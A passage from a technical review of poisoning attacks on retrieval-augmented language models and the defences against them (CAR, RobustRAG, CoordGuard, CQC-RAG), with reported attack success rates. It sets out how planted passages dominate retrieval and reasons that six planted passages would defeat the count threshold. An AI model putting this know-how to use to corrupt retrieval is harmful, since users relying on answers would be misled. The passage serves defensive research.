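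Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, measured this concentration with three planted passages per question. At least one reached the top five in 94.1% of cases, and all three did in 52.9%, which gave the attacker a majority of the five. These rates may be somewhat high, because the experimenters put the planted passages among the 50 candidates from a first search. A real attacker's passages would have to get through that search as well.

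A list of 100 passages, as in the experiments of Weller and colleagues, is much harder to dominate, but a false answer needs only six of them to pass CAR.

### What rewording recovered

Zou and colleagues tried rewording the questions as a defence. GPT-4 wrote five paraphrases of each targeted question, and the system ran a separate search for each paraphrase and answered it. The table shows the results for an attacker without access to the retriever.

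| Questions | Attack success, original wording | Attack success, paraphrased | Planted share of retrieved passages, original | Planted share, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 97% | 87% | 96% | 83% |
| HotpotQA | 99% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| MS-MARCO | 91% | 79% | 89% | 70% |

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article, the paraphrases found no clean passages. The small drop in attack success there must have another cause, such as the reader responding differently to the new wording. On the other two sets, paraphrasing brought in some clean passages, but most of the retrieved passages still came from the attacker. A plain majority vote over these searches would not have helped much, because most votes would have gone to the false answer.

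This result counts against paraphrasing, but it tests only part of the redundancy method. GPT-4's paraphrases kept the meaning of each question, whereas a good rewrite in the Weller method changes it. A text planted for a question about Obama's birthplace should match a question about Ann Dunham's first child less closely. The system also retrieved 5 passages instead of 100, which left almost no room for clean ones, and it had no check on its answers like CAR.

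The attack differs too, because the attacker in the Weller experiments overwrites the correct answer, while this one leaves every correct passage in the collection. A defence that retrieves enough passages should therefore still find a correct one.

Zou and colleagues also tested the attack with 50 retrieved passages, only about five of which were planted. It still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions. Counting the passages that support each answer should catch this kind of mistake.

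### Five planted passages against a threshold of six

The following arithmetic is an inference from the two designs, and neither team tested it. Suppose the retriever returns 100 passages, *m* of them planted with the false answer. Let *b* be the number of honest passages that happen to contain the same string. If the reader gives the false answer, CAR accepts it when

*m* + *b* > 5.

If an attacker plants five passages and no others match by accident, the count is five and CAR rejects the answer. The count can't exceed five for any of the ten rewritten questions either, because there are only five planted passages to find. The false answer would therefore get no votes, however often the reader gave it.

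If the attacker plants just one more passage, a sixth, in the collection of millions of texts, CAR accepts the false answer to the original question and the method stops there.

Even five poisoned passages can be enough if *b* is at least one. In one example from *PoisonedRAG*, the attacker tries to make the system name Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI. Cook is famous enough that an honest passage about technology companies might mention him, which would bring the count to six.

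The method must also find the correct answer after rejecting the false one. If the planted texts lead the reader model to the false answer in all eleven searches, the method has no other answer to return.

Systems that retrieve fewer passages would also need a lower threshold. With five passages, as in the main *PoisonedRAG* experiments, no count can exceed five, so CAR would reject every answer.

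### Why copies are not extra witnesses

Agreement between sources is good evidence when they would not all make the same mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a page is four times as likely to give a particular answer when that answer is right as when it is wrong. If the odds start even, one page giving the answer raises them to 4 to 1, and three independent pages raise them to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1. If the second and third pages copied the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1, because the copies would repeat its answer whether or not it was right.

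Six texts from one attacker are worse evidence than six copies of an honest page, because even the attacker's first text is no evidence that its answer is true. CAR counts all six texts in full, and it also counts honest websites in full when they have all repeated the same error.

In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026) separated repetition from diversity in an experiment without false documents. They used 1,900 questions about fictional events, so the models could not answer from memory. Each model received one to five documents that supported the correct answer. These were exact copies of one document, paraphrases of it, or documents from different genres, such as news stories and blog posts.

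Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answered 72.6% of the questions correctly from a single document. It scored 72.1% with five copies, 71.6% with five paraphrases, and 87.8% with five documents from different genres. The four models tested gave between 17% and 47% more correct answers with five genres than with five copies.

These results show what helps a model find an answer, not whether the answer is true. A second document may help simply because it states the fact more clearly. But the results suggest that four more copies add almost nothing useful, even though they raise CAR's count by four.

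Ross and colleagues also checked 252 questions for which no document contained the expected answer or a close match to it, so a string count would find no support for that answer. The same model's score still rose from 41.7% with one document to 64.7% with five genres.

When documents conflict, copies have a harmful effect. Ross and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Atharv Naphade in which paraphrased repetition changed a model's position more readily than the same number of diverse documents. In another study, Schuster, Gautam and Markert found that exact repetition from one source swayed models as strongly as a real preference among several sources. So the reader model may already overcount copies before CAR counts them again.

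One fix is to count articles or websites instead of passages. A vandal could then not pass the test by editing one long article. It would help less against an attacker who writes new pages, who can put them on several sites. Removing duplicates would not help much either. When Zou and colleagues deleted all exact duplicates, attack success did not change, because the planted texts all had different wording.

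### Answering from each passage separately

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, also rely on agreement, but they limit how much any one passage can contribute. Their defence, RobustRAG, isolates the passages and then combines the answers. One version works as follows:

1. The system splits the retrieved passages into groups, by default one passage per group.
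2. The language model answers the question from each group alone, or says that it doesn't know.
3. The system extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer.
4. It discards keywords with low counts. The model then answers the question from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages.

If all ten passages produce an answer, a keyword is kept only if its count is at least two. One corrupted passage can add only one to any count, so a false keyword that appears only in that passage's answer is dropped. In the Weller method, by contrast, one persuasive passage can determine the answer that CAR then checks.

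This design allows a guarantee about how much an attacker can affect the answer. In the simplest case, a multiple-choice question decided by vote, an attacker who controls one passage can add one vote to the runner-up. If the other passages put the correct answer ahead by two or more votes, nothing the attacker writes can change the result. For free-text answers, Xiang and colleagues work through every set of keywords that could survive and take the worst answer the model produces.

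On 100 questions from Natural Questions, with one of ten passages corrupted, they certified between 26% and 36% of the answers as correct, depending on the model and version. Accuracy without an attack was between 53% and 62%. The certified figure is a minimum that holds whatever text the corrupted passage contains. The real attacks they tried succeeded at most 15% of the time. These percentages can't be compared with the Weller paper's filtered exact-match scores.

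The guarantee holds only if useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones, a condition that applies to any defence based on counting. Otherwise, as Xiang and colleagues point out, even a person could not work out the right answer from the passages alone. On another question set, their method's certified accuracy fell to zero when five of the ten passages were corrupt.

RobustRAG's developers cite Weller and colleagues for rewriting questions to introduce redundancy. They criticise two other defences as heuristics with no formal guarantee. They don't call the Weller method a heuristic, but it has no formal guarantee either. The method might still be useful to them, because they call for defences that reduce the number of corrupted passages before RobustRAG reads them, and query augmentation acts at that stage. A system could use rewritten questions to find cleaner passages and then answer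 from each one separately. Neither team tested this combination.

### Weighing sources, removing clusters and comparing wordings

Some later defences that use agreement also give more weight to reliable sources. *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences by Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), lists RA-RAG and ReliabilityRAG as examples. ReliabilityRAG checks for contradictions between documents and keeps a large set that don't contradict each other, favouring more reliable documents.

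Source weighting would help against Thomas Germain's blog post about hot dogs, since a personal blog deserves little weight. It would help much less against a falsified Wikipedia article, because people normally trust Wikipedia.

It also works poorly when the passages that agree are the attacker's. Li and colleagues tested ReliabilityRAG and RobustRAG with three planted passages competing for five places. Among questions where at least one planted passage got a place, the attack succeeded 51.2% of the time with either defence and 57.6% with none. Both defences also cut accuracy on clean data from 32.8% to 21.6%. Attack success was 22.8% with one planted passage in the list and 59.1% with three. RobustRAG's guarantee doesn't cover lists where most of the passages are the attacker's, so these results don't contradict it.

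Their own defence, CoordGuard, treats close agreement as a warning sign. It converts the question and passages into lists of numbers and gives each pair of passages, *i* and *j*, the score

*W*(*i*, *j*) = *S*(*i*, *j*) × min(*s*(*i*), *s*(*j*)),

where *S* is the similarity between the two passages and *s* is each passage's similarity to the question. A pair scores highly only if the passages resemble each other and both are relevant. CoordGuard links the pairs that stand out and removes the group that is most alike, relevant and large.

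Always removing that group cut attack success from 57.6% to 16.7%. Removing random passages instead left it at about 48%, so the choice of passages mattered. But accuracy on clean data fell from 32.8% to 19.2%, a loss of about two-fifths of the system's correct answers. Genuine passages about the same fact also resemble each other, and CoordGuard often removed them.

A milder version, which acts only on unusually high scores, kept clean accuracy at 31.5% but let 33.1% of attacks succeed. It is probably more usable, since most questions are not attacked.

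CAR and CoordGuard thus treat very similar evidence in opposite ways. CAR counts six closely matching passages in favour of an answer, while CoordGuard may delete all six. We can't tell which is right from the number of passages without some information about where they came from.

Sun, Liu and Shao (2026), in *CQC-RAG*, also rewrite the question, but they retrieve one set of documents and reorder it for each wording. The model answers from each ordering, then rates its confidence in every candidate answer under every wording. The final score is the average confidence minus a penalty for variation, so an answer that gets high confidence under only one wording scores poorly.

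Reordering also helped in the real Ed Stafford case. CQC-RAG scored 4.76 points higher on exact match than the best earlier multi-query method on TriviaQA, and 9.12 points higher on MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps.

Sun and colleagues designed their method for irrelevant or misleading documents in general, not for deliberate attacks. They require every rewrite to keep the exact meaning and names of the original, so a rewrite can't lead to Ann Dunham's page, and the method doesn't search for new pages anyway. A planted passage that closely matches the question could also keep the model's confidence high under every wording. Because the method favors stable answers, it would then favor the false one.

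Recent attack studies have not filled the gap left by *PoisonedRAG*. The five defences in *DenialRAG* (2026) include RobustRAG and paraphrasing the question. *Cordon-MAS* also uses both as baselines, and one of its attacks consists of planted documents that support each other. *RAGSentinel* (2026) compares its defence with five others, including RobustRAG. None of these comparisons includes the full redundancy method.
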